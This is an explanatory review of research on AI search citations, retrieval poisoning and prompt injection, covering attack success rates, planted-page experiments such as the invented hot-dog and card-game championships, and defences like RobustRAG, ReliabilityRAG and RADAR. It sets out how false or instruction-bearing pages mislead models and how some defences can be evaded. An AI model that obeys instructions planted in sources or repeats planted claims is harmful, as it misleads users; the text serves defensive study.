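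The design may have made this rule look more important than it is. The distractors were randomly chosen facts of the same kind, so they would usually have been about another country. This means that a text naming the right country would usually have contained the answer too. A distractor about Uganda that didn't name its capital would better test whether the country's name alone is enough.

Changing the strength of the components gives further evidence that citing and answering are partly separate. Amplifying them by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed and had almost no effect on its answers. Weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but made the answers slightly less accurate. The separation was less clear on harder questions with several documents, where amplification also raised answer accuracy from 55% to 64%. The researchers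 didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so citing and answering may share components. The results also come from one small model.

### Right answers with incomplete citations

Sometimes a model gives the right answer but doesn't cite a document that the answer depends on. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) calls this *citation failure* and distinguishes it from response failure, in which the answer itself is wrong. In the paper's example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The answer needs both documents as evidence, but a model may cite only the second.

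The test covered 18 models, usually with 20 documents per question. The table gives the share of necessary documents that each model cited, counting only questions it answered correctly. The score ignores surplus citations.

| Model | One document, answer stated directly | Two to four linked Wikipedia passages | Several synthetic news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
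| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

All but the smallest models almost always cited the right document when a single document stated the answer. When the answer required several documents, models tended to cite too few. They were most likely to cite the document containing the final answer and much less likely to cite those that supplied earlier steps.

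A document the model doesn't cite may not have influenced its answer. If the model learned the capital in training, it can identify it without a document. Omitting the document would then hide evidence from the reader but accurately reflect how the model reached the answer. This explanation is less likely for the synthetic news articles, because their events are invented. GPT-5.2 still omitted about 6% of the necessary documents there and Llama-3.3-70B omitted 39%, although some correct answers may have been guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

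Buchmann and Gurevych found that, on the linked Wikipedia passages, models cited more completely when they might have seen the relevant information in training. They had expected the opposite. The result fits the idea that a model can recognise the right document to cite without depending on it for the answer.

### Reading citations from attention

If the model's computation contains evidence that the citation markers omit, software might produce better citations by reading the computation directly. The method in *Reading Citations from Attention* has the model write an answer with no instructions about citations. As the model writes, the method records the attention of one head, chosen in advance because its attention tended to fall on supporting sentences. For each clause, the method cites the source sentences if the head's attention is concentrated on a few of them, and cites nothing if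 the attention is spread widely.

The method's citations scored 82.7 to 86.4 on a 100-point measure that combines how fully they support the answer with how relevant they are. LongCite-8B, a model trained to cite, scored 72.0 with its own markers and 86.4 when the method took citations from its attention instead. The model's attention evidently pointed to better evidence than its markers did. These figures call for some caution because GPT-4o judged the citations and the paper's limitations section describes an unrelated method.

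Buchmann and Gurevych found more mixed results with six models. Attention gave better citations than the models' own markers on long answers about scientific articles and government reports. It did worse on yes-or-no answers and on documents that supplied early steps in a chain of reasoning. Two of the larger Qwen models also gave better citations with their own markers than with attention on the controlled tests. Combining markers, attention and a conventional retriever gave the best average for every model.

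Both studies scored the attention-based citations on whether they supported the answer, so the scores don't show that the cited sources shaped it. AT2 provides better evidence that attention can track influence, because it was checked against the effects of removing sources.

### When a citation is a good guide to influence

A citation is the strongest evidence that a page shaped the answer when the fact wasn't in the model's training data, only one retrieved page contains it and the answer states it directly. The model could then have taken the fact only from that page, and the models that Buchmann and Gurevych tested rarely cited the wrong page in such simple cases. Recent news from a single outlet would often meet these conditions.

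Citations probably overstate a page's influence when the answer is a well-known fact, because the model could have given the same answer without the page. When an answer combines several pages, citations tend to understate the influence of those that supplied the intermediate steps. If several pages contain the same fact, a single citation credits one page for an effect they share. If a model misreads a page, a tool that adds citations only where it finds support may leave out the page that caused the mistake.

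No one knows how often each of these failures occurs in commercial AI search. Most of the experiments that planted phrases, removed sources or measured model internals used a single model or small open models, and the data from commercial services measure how closely answers resemble sources, not whether the sources shaped them. A developer with access to the whole system could remove each cited page, then groups of uncited pages, and compare the effects on the answer. Until then, someone investigating a wrong answer should start with its citations but also check the uncited pages the model received.

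## What one false source does to an answer

Some wrong answers begin with a page that someone published to mislead. *Poisoning* means placing false text where a search system may find it, so that the model treats it as evidence, like any other page, and repeats it. In *prompt injection*, the model treats text placed in a source as an instruction. A page that falsely describes a supplement as safe for children is poisoning, while a page that tells the model to recommend the supplement contains an injection.

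A developer can train a model to disregard orders in web pages, since a page has no authority to give any, but a model that disregarded the claims in web pages would gain nothing from searching. Both poisoning, which plants false claims, and injection, which plants orders, can be very effective. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on questions that people had typed into Google. The attack success rate, which is the fraction of questions on which the model gives the answer the attacker chose, was 62% for a basic poisoning attack and 94% for a basic injection.

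### Being retrieved and being believed

A false text must clear two hurdles to change an answer. The search has to return it, and the model then has to use it. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. If a model never makes the false claim without first retrieving the false text, the overall success rate is a product:

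$$P(\text{adopted}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The last term is the probability that the model adopts the claim once it has retrieved the text.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both parts for deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. They used 100 research tasks, each paired with a false conclusion they had checked against authoritative sources, and placed up to three documents supporting that conclusion in the material the agent could search. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models.

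| Program | Model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted the conclusion once retrieved | Adopted it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow | Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow | Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| WebThinker | Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker | Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

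Two models can have similar totals for different reasons. With WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro often failed to find the false documents but usually accepted them when it found them. Qwen3.5-397B nearly always found them and accepted them about half the time. Better filtering of search results would probably help Intern-S1-Pro more, and better checking of claims would probably help Qwen3.5-397B more. The retrieval rates are high because the researchers put the documents directly into the agents' search material. On the open web, a new page may never appear in the results.

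### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested how much damage one false article can do when true ones are easy to find. They used GPT-5 to create four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the people, laws and events were invented, a model couldn't rely on facts from its training. The researchers also removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without searching. This left 587 questions with short, exact answers.

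Each search returned ten titles with snippets and site names, and the agent could open any article in full. It had up to 100 rounds of tool use, far more than it needed. The prompt included a warning that some articles might contain errors or fabrications, and advice to compare several sources. In half the runs, the researchers placed a single false article at the top of the first search. All the true articles remained available.

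| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every percentage covers 5,870 runs, ten for each question. The two smallest models failed almost every question even without the false article, so the evidence comes from the other four, whose accuracy fell by about two thirds or more when it was added. These figures are not attack success rates, because a wrong answer doesn't have to match the false article.

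The agents made few extra tool calls when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 without it and 6.61 with it, counting searches and articles opened. The models also still reported high confidence in their answers. One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave it as $2.5 million, and the false article gave it as $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

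GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles on the same question, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million, so opening an accurate page did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude Opus 5 did better in Xiao and Yu's tests that listed the misleading document first, where opening the correct document was enough for it to answer correctly.

Shah and Ozgur gave a random sample of 50 questions to people, who used the same search tool. The participants answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. This shows that the questions were answerable, but it isn't a precise comparison with the models. All 50 questions came from one world, and each appeared once with the false article and once without it, so a participant might have remembered an answer. Participants also received more explicit instructions than the agents did to treat every source as potentially unreliable.

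The experiment compared a false article in first place with no false article at all, so it can't separate the effects of appearing in the results, having persuasive content and ranking first. It shows that one top-ranked false source is enough to mislead these agents, but not that the same article would do less harm at rank 5 or rank 10. Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents rely too heavily on the first result, and they recommend testing other ranks.

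### One false document anywhere in the results

Zhu and colleagues found that the rank of the false documents hardly mattered. They moved the documents to the beginning or end of a list of search results, or left them where they ranked by relevance. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first, 64.5% when they came last and 65.5% when they stayed in place. The rate varied by no more than 6 percentage points for any of the six combinations of program and model.

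A report counted only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, so mentioning or rejecting it wasn't enough. A language model made these judgements and agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports. Without any false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did. Further documents added little:

| False documents available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
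|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports adopting the false conclusion | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

In Google's Gemini Deep Research, by contrast, adoption rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files while its web search remained on. An agent may treat a supplied file differently from a page it found itself, so this result is hard to compare with the others.

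The apparent source of a document had more effect than its rank. When the same conclusion appeared to come from a low-authority institution instead of a leading one, average adoption in the six open-source combinations fell from 61.0% to 46.2%, and Gemini's adoption fell from 54% to 8%. This fits the evidence from ordinary retrieval that a passage's content often matters more than its place in the list.

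When writing reports, the agents adopted false conclusions from documents that their own models could identify as misleading when asked to check them. Before the experiment, five models with web search checked every document separately, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. The five included all three models that later ran the research programs.

### Why rank matters to some agents and not others

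The two studies' results are compatible, since Shah and Ozgur never varied the false article's rank. Xiao and Yu did vary it, and unlike Zhu and colleagues, they found that rank clearly affected most of their agents.

How the agents read search results probably explains much of this difference. Xiao and Yu allowed only three tool calls, so rank could determine which documents an agent opened. DeerFlow keeps the documents it retrieves and passes them to the component that writes the report, while WebThinker condenses them into a memory that it consults later. If a program processes all ten results, a false document has almost as much influence in tenth place as in first. In Shah and Ozgur's fictional worlds, the agents chose what to open and often stopped early. With the false article present, GPT-5 made fewer than five tool calls on 38% of questions, and o3 on 58%. Rank might well have mattered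 for these agents, but only an experiment that moved the article to different ranks could show it.

The tasks also differed. Shah and Ozgur asked for one exact answer, which several true articles supported, so an agent that kept reading would usually find an article that contradicted the false one. Zhu and colleagues asked for long reports, and some of their false conclusions were about things that don't exist, such as an invented feature of a chemistry program. Ordinary pages are unlikely to deny that a feature exists if nobody has heard of it, so more searching may find nothing that contradicts the false document, whatever its rank.

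The timing of a false document can matter much more than its rank. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 44.2% when they could appear in later searches. Adoption rose to 85.5% when the documents arrived in the last search before writing, even though they were at the end of the list. Late arrival guaranteed that the agent received the documents, but this can't account for the whole increase. With late arrival, adoption ranged from 77% to 94% across the six combinations, compared with 51% to 81% for documents that agents had retrieved in the ordinary way. One explanation is that an agent about to write has no further chance to find better evidence.

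Timing had a similar effect on pages that were true but misleading. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent had received. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test, and by 17.3 in the worst case. It fell further when the documents appeared later. Fact-checking the pages would not prevent this error, because the agent has to notice that they answer a different question.

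Further searching can help an agent recover from a false source. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on requests for product recommendations, using 72,039 real web pages and 770 pages promoting fake brands. Agents that searched and opened pages themselves were better at keeping fake brands out of their final answers than models that received the retrieved pages all at once. But they were not consistently better at recognising false evidence. They may have avoided some fake brands simply because they found enough information about real ones.

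Order also matters little when a model receives a few passages directly. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) placed a false passage in each of the five positions in a prompt. Its success rate stayed between 93% and 95% with Mistral-7B and between 89% and 93% with Llama 3.1 8B.

### How newer models respond

Shah and Ozgur tested only OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on models that included newer ones, such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Each attack added one false document to a collection from which the model received five passages. The attacks' average success rate was 12 to 30 percentage points lower on four stronger models than on four cheaper ones, but it still ranged from 43% to 65% on the stronger models, depending on the attack.

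How well a model resisted one attack didn't reliably predict how well it resisted another. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded between 29% and 91% of the time, depending on the attack and which of three sets of questions was used. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to every attack in nearly every set, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

These rates may overstate the damage. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a response that mentioned the false answer to reject it would also count. A model that explains why two sources conflict could score worse than one that picks the right source without mentioning the conflict.

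Apparent agreement between sources remains a problem for newer agents. Bi and colleagues kept the fake brand, the false claim and the number of false pages the same, and varied how well supported the claim appeared. The agents became worse at recognising the false evidence when several signals seemed to confirm it. An agent that compares sources, as is usually advised, can still be misled if it doesn't check whether they are independent.

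### Who publishes the pages that AI search cites

Outside the laboratory, someone who wants to mislead a model must first publish on a site that the search is likely to return. Mochizuki and colleagues asked how hard that would be for the sites that AI systems cite. They put 280 questions about the policies of American and Japanese political parties to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five times each, in September 2025. They then sorted the cited pages by publisher:

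- *Primary sources* are the official sites of the party in the question.
- *Low-barrier sources* are social platforms, personal blogs and other sites where people can publish freely.
- *Medium-barrier sources* are news outlets and companies that review what they publish.
- *High-barrier sources* are universities and governments.

The sites of rival parties formed a separate group. Primary sources received 61% to 63% of each model's citations for Japanese questions, but for American questions they received 44% of GPT-5's citations, 28% of Claude's and 27% of Gemini's. Low-barrier sources were the largest known vulnerability in Gemini's citations, making up 31% of them for American questions and 20% for Japanese questions.

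*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026), a follow-up using answers from May 2026, found large differences between the models. GPT-5 gave low-barrier sources at most 0.1% of its citations in both the United States and Japan, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 12.9% and 17.2%, respectively. Claude relied most on medium-barrier sources, which received 59.3% of its American citations. Gemini's American share of low-barrier sources was much smaller than in 2025, but the questions and the Gemini model had both changed, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

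How often the models cited a party's own sites also depended on the party. For questions about the Republican Party, which was in power, those sites received 0.9% of the citations from Claude and from Gemini. For the other American parties, primary sources received about 20%. A large party attracts much more coverage by others, which may crowd out its own pages. Telling the models about a user's political views and knowledge barely changed the kinds of publisher they cited.

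These categories describe how easily someone could publish a page, not how often anyone has planted false information there, so a page's category doesn't show whether it is accurate. In the 2025 data, low-barrier pages tended to match the wording of the answers less closely than primary and high-barrier pages did, which suggests that models often cited low-barrier pages without drawing on them heavily.

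User-edited pages are a particular concern when many searches return the same ones. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that research agents repeatedly used the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia for topics like investments and antivirus software. When the researchers tested adding a short text to one such page, agents retrieved it in 57% to 76% of runs for a topic and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. An attacker may therefore not need a well-ranked website, because they can add a comment or edit to a page that already ranks well.

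### Planted pages that became the answer

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He made up a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the website doesn't get much traffic. Yet Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within a day, though Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

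The topic made this unusually easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed virtually no searches for hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Hardly anyone else had a reason to write about them, so the planted article had almost no competition.

In a second case, Stoner invented a world championship for *6 Nimmt!*, a real card game from 1994, and announced winning it on a new website that cost about $12. A paragraph in the game's Wikipedia article repeated the claim and cited the website. Several chatbots then named Stoner as the champion. The two pages looked like separate evidence, but the Wikipedia paragraph's only source was the website. The paragraph had stayed up since early 2025 and disappeared within minutes of Stoner publishing an account of the experiment.

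Both authors chose questions on which they expected to succeed, so their cases don't show how often a false source changes an answer, only that it can. Results were more mixed in a test described by Southern (2026) in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about several topics on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited an invented concept within a week, but the posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

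### Questions with few sources

A *data void* is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable information, such as a new product name, an obscure contest or an event that happened an hour ago. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids in five subject areas, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

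The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42.3% when it was on one of the more visible kinds of site. The services evidently still had trouble finding it on the least visible sites, even with little competition. Nearly all the answers in which the page appeared used its content and linked to it. Only 26.8% of the answers that used the content included a warning about it, so about one in five of all answers repeated it without a warning. Sceptical questions helped slightly at most. The study found no large differences between the three services, but it was too small to rule out moderate ones.

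When few pages address a question, a false page can more easily enter the search results and influence the answer. Suppose a search returns ten pages and only eight pages on the web address the question. A new page on the subject may then enter the results without displacing any of them. If thousands of pages address the question, the new page has to outrank nearly all of them. Once the model has the false page, there may also be no other page to contradict it and nothing in the model's training to compare it with.

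Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of attacks shows how much competing texts can help. They made two larger versions of a standard document collection by adding more texts that contained the correct answers. The table gives results for their basic poisoning attack. Its middle row is a score from 0 to 1 for how successfully the false texts got into the search results.

| | Original collection | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
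|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score of the false texts | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Attack success rate | 62% | 11% | 3% |

The success rate fell faster than the retrieval score. This suggests that the correct texts both kept false ones out of the prompt and counteracted those that got in. But one of the other attacks still succeeded on 44% of questions from a different collection, even after the largest addition of correct texts.

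Giving the model more text is much less effective. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept one false passage in the prompt and increased the total number of passages from one to 20. The attack success rate rose slightly for Mistral-7B, from 87% to 93%, and fell slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 86% to 83%. More passages protect an answer only if they include good evidence and the model uses it. The passages added here came from an ordinary search, so many may not have contained the correct answer.

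This also explains why having many sources doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Shah and Ozgur's fictional worlds contained several true articles for each false one, but GPT-5 often failed to read the true ones or to prefer them. In one respect the agents were close to a data void, because they had no knowledge from training to check the claims against.

Well-known falsehoods are a different case, because reliable publishers have often rebutted them. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Rebuttals can help a model both through its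 training and through the pages it retrieves, but the test doesn't separate the two.

Shopping questions show the same contrast between well-covered and obscure subjects. The firm Podqi asked three services where to buy products from about 151 brands and checked the answers for shops that impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold counterfeits. Perplexity showed such sites in 15% of answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4% (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away. Smaller brands seemed the most affected. They probably have fewer genuine pages to compete with an imitation, and a shopper asking about an unfamiliar brand is less likely to notice a wrong address.

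## Defences that compare sources and weigh them by search rank

In several of the attacks above, the model followed a false source even though it also had true ones. One remedy is to have the model answer from each source separately and then compare the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with a system called RobustRAG.

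Given ten passages, RobustRAG has the model answer ten times, from one passage each time, so a false passage can corrupt only its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, the system then takes a vote. Suppose nine passages give six votes to option A and three to option B, and the tenth passage is false. It can raise B to four votes at most, so A still wins. False passages cannot change the winner as long as its lead among the other passages is larger than the number of false ones.

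Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" don't match word for word. RobustRAG has two methods for them. One extracts keywords from the answers, counts how many answers contain each one, and has the model write a final answer using only the frequent keywords. The other adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. In both methods, one passage can change a total by only a limited amount.

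This limit let Xiang and colleagues work out every answer that one false passage could produce for a test question, whatever the passage's text and rank. They certified the question if all of those answers were right. With Mistral-7B and ten passages, they certified 71% of 100 multiple-choice questions about current events, but only 38% when the same questions had no options. The keyword method did better under two known attacks than in the worst case, still correctly answering 72% of the questions without options. Certification requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can measure performance on a test set but can't guarantee that an answer to a new question is right.

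RobustRAG loses quality on long answers. Mistral-7B's biographies scored 78.4 out of 100 without a defence, 64.8 with the keyword method and 71.2 with the better version of the token method. A list of keywords leaves out much of what a biography says. Answering from each passage separately also works only for questions that a single passage can settle, and Xiang and colleagues tested only those. It does not suit the earlier question about the Kinshasa coup, which needs two passages.

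### The largest group of sources that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, kept the separate answers but used them only to choose documents. The model writes its final answer from the full text of the chosen documents, which preserves detail that a keyword list loses. Three of the six researchers had also worked on RobustRAG. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The system drops any document for which the model answers "I don't know".
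2. A smaller language model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. At 50% or more, the system records a contradiction.
3. A program finds the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other.
4. If several sets are equally large, the program compares their highest-ranked documents, then their second highest, and so on, and keeps the set with the better ranks.
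5. The model answers the question from that set.

Ten documents give 45 pairs to compare and 1,024 possible subsets. Twenty documents give about a million subsets, which an ordinary computer can check in milliseconds.

Suppose a search returns three pages about when a museum opens. The page at rank 1 falsely gives nine o'clock, and the pages at ranks 2 and 3 give ten. The program keeps the largest set of pages that agree and uses rank only to break ties, so it discards the false page.

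If the search returns only two pages and they contradict each other, each page forms a set of one, and the tie-break keeps the page at rank 1, whether it is true or false. If that page is false, the defence removes the true page before the model writes its answer, whereas an undefended model would have received both.

When larger groups are tied, the tie-break also favours the one that contains the first result. If false pages hold ranks 1 and 4 and true pages hold ranks 2 and 3, the false pair wins because its best rank is higher. An attacker with the top result may therefore need only as many false pages as there are true ones.

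Such close contests are probably common, because many search results don't contain the answer. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 19% to 31% of the documents Google returned for a test question contained the right answer word for word, depending on the set of questions. Of ten results, perhaps two or three would be left to outvote a false page and its copies. The contradiction test also counts copies as separate sources, as it would have done with the two pages about the invented card-game championship.

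### What the guarantee assumes

The simplest guarantee is that the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another consists of exactly the honest ones. It assumes that the contradiction test is perfect and that fewer than half of the documents are false. The honest documents all agree, so they form such a set, and it contains more than half of the documents. Every false document contradicts every honest one, so a set that includes a false document can't include any honest ones and must be smaller.

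Real tests make mistakes, and the guarantee for an imperfect test allows at most one fifth of the documents to be false. It also limits two error rates:

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

Here m is the number of honest documents, ε₁ is the chance that the test reports a contradiction between two honest documents, and ε₂ is the chance that it misses one between an honest and a false document. μ is below one half, and δ is between 0 and 1. If errors on different pairs are independent, the chance that a false document enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the list grows.

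For 20 documents, four of them false, and μ = 1/4, ε₁ must be below 1.6% and ε₂ below about 25%. The limit on ε₁ is demanding and becomes stricter as honest documents are added. The model that Shen and colleagues used for the test classifies about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those scores aren't directly comparable with ε₁, but they give no reason to expect an error rate as low as 1.6%. The guarantee is also weak for short lists. In this example, at the limit for ε₁, one term of the proof alone allows a failure probability of 54%.

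To estimate what happens with ordinary lists, Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random patterns of contradictions for each setting, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% or 40% chance of a missed contradiction. False documents rarely entered a largest set unless more than about three of 10 documents, or seven of 20, were false.

The simulations also treat errors as independent, but an attacker could make them correlated. A false answer worded to escape the test would probably escape it against every honest document. Shen and colleagues tried such an attack, using a false document that makes the model answer "A or B" when the right answer is A. When ranked first of 50, the document entered the final selection for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because "A or B" is also a weaker falsehood, and the model often chose A when other documents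 supported it.

Shen and colleagues also reversed the test's verdicts at random. With half of them reversed, the verdicts carried no information, yet Mistral-7B still answered 51% of questions correctly when the false document was ranked last of ten, compared with 12% without a defence. Some of the protection must therefore come from something other than detecting contradictions. One likely reason is that selecting fewer documents often leaves out the false one by chance, especially when ties are broken in favour of higher-ranked documents.

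### Sampling by rank

Fifty documents have more than a quadrillion possible sets, too many to check one by one. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues therefore use random samples and give the document at rank *i* the weight

$$w_i = \frac{0.9^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{50} 0.9^{\,j-1}}$$

The first document gets about 10% of the total weight and the top five about 41%. The document at rank 25 gets 0.8%, and the last gets 0.06%. The system draws two documents according to these weights, has the model answer from the pair, and repeats this 20 times. It then checks the 20 answers for contradictions and selects the largest set of pairs whose answers agree.

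Of 20 sampled pairs, about four include the top document, while the document at rank 50 has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any. The sampling version protects against low-ranked falsehoods largely by leaving out the pages that contain them, so it will also miss a true answer that only a low-ranked page contains.

Here the guarantee depends on the weight of the false documents rather than their number. If they hold 10% of the weight, a pair contains none of them 81% of the time, and there is at least a 97.9% chance that at least half of the 20 pairs contain none. But when Shen and colleagues put one false document at rank 1, it still entered Mistral-7B's final selection for 61.4% of questions about current events, compared with 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. They note that a false document at rank 1 holds more weight once the system has removed irrelevant documents, so its share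 was probably well above 10%.

### Attacks in first and last place

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with 50 documents, one of which contained a prompt injection. The question figures are the percentage answered correctly from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. GPT-4o scored the biographies out of 100.

| Task and defence | No attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 25 | Attack at rank 50 |
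|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, none | 65.4 | 30.2 | 55.2 | 49.4 |
| Questions, RobustRAG | 63.4 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 68.6 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| Biographies, none | 81.2 | 75.3 | 43.1 | 10.0 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 65.7 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 81.3 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 78.2 |

Without a defence, an attack at rank 1 cut accuracy on the questions from 65.4% to 30.2%. With the sampling version of ReliabilityRAG, accuracy fell from 68.6% to 60.8%. RobustRAG, which does not use rank, did almost as well against this attack. ReliabilityRAG's advantage was greater against attacks lower in the list, and on biographies, where it avoided most of RobustRAG's loss of quality.

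Much of this protection is against planted instructions rather than planted claims. When Shen and colleagues planted a false statement at rank 1 instead of an instruction, accuracy on the same questions fell only to 59.0% without a defence, compared with 63.6% with ReliabilityRAG. False statements did more harm on questions about current events, where accuracy fell from 71% to 45% without a defence and from 77% to 64% with ReliabilityRAG.

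An injection in the last-ranked document sometimes did far more damage than one in the first. Without a defence, an injection at rank 1 lowered GPT-4o-mini's biography score by about six points, while one at rank 50 lowered it by 71. With ten documents, undefended Mistral-7B answered 64% of the current-events questions correctly without an attack, 49% with an injection at rank 1 and 12% with one at rank 10. Llama 3.2 3B had almost the same results. Shen and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B gives more weight to text near the end of the list.

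The most trusted position in the list therefore does not always have the most influence on the answer. ReliabilityRAG's weights happened to suit these models because they were lowest at the positions where an injection often did the most damage.

### Results with larger models

Shen and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and 2024. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *RADAR* with DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Grok-4-fast, which are larger but also now well behind the best available models. The table covers questions about current events with 50 documents and one prompt injection. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate.

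| Model and defence | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 35% / 65% | 60% / 23% |
| DeepSeek, RobustRAG | 69% / 9% | 71% / 4% |
| DeepSeek, ReliabilityRAG | 67% / 18% | 76% / 3% |
| GPT-4o, none | 53% / 39% | 64% / 24% |
| GPT-4o, RobustRAG | 69% / 15% | 72% / 8% |
| GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG | 67% / 23% | 74% / 3% |
| Grok-4-fast, none | 15% / 84% | 42% / 43% |
| Grok-4-fast, RobustRAG | 63% / 10% | 69% / 2% |
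| Grok-4-fast, ReliabilityRAG | 62% / 28% | 76% / 3% |

Both defences helped every model, and the differences between them are what weighting by rank should produce. In all three models, ReliabilityRAG had the higher accuracy of the two when the attack was at rank 50, but also the higher attack success rate when it was at rank 1. Without a defence, an attack did more harm at rank 1 for these short answers, but still at rank 50 for biographies. On biographies, undefended GPT-4o's accuracy score was 39.2 with an injection at rank 1 of 50 and 8.8 with one at rank 50.

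Several false documents at the top can defeat the sampling version. When Chen and colleagues put injections at ranks 1, 2 and 3 of 50, the attack succeeded on 50% of questions with ReliabilityRAG and 25% with RobustRAG. The top three documents make up 6% of the list but hold 27% of the sampling weight. Even before the system removes irrelevant documents, only about 53% of sampled pairs would contain no injection. With the three injections at the bottom of the list, the attack succeeded on 3% of questions.

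RADAR, the system that Chen and colleagues designed, also starts with separate answers. It divides the documents into those to keep and those to reject by finding the split with the lowest total cost. Rejecting a document that many others support adds to the cost, as does keeping one that conflicts with well-supported documents or separating two that agree. The system multiplies each document's support by

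$$e^{-i/k}$$

where *i* is its rank and *k* is the number of documents. In a list of 50, the first document counts about 2.7 times as much as the last, compared with about 175 times in ReliabilityRAG's sampling.

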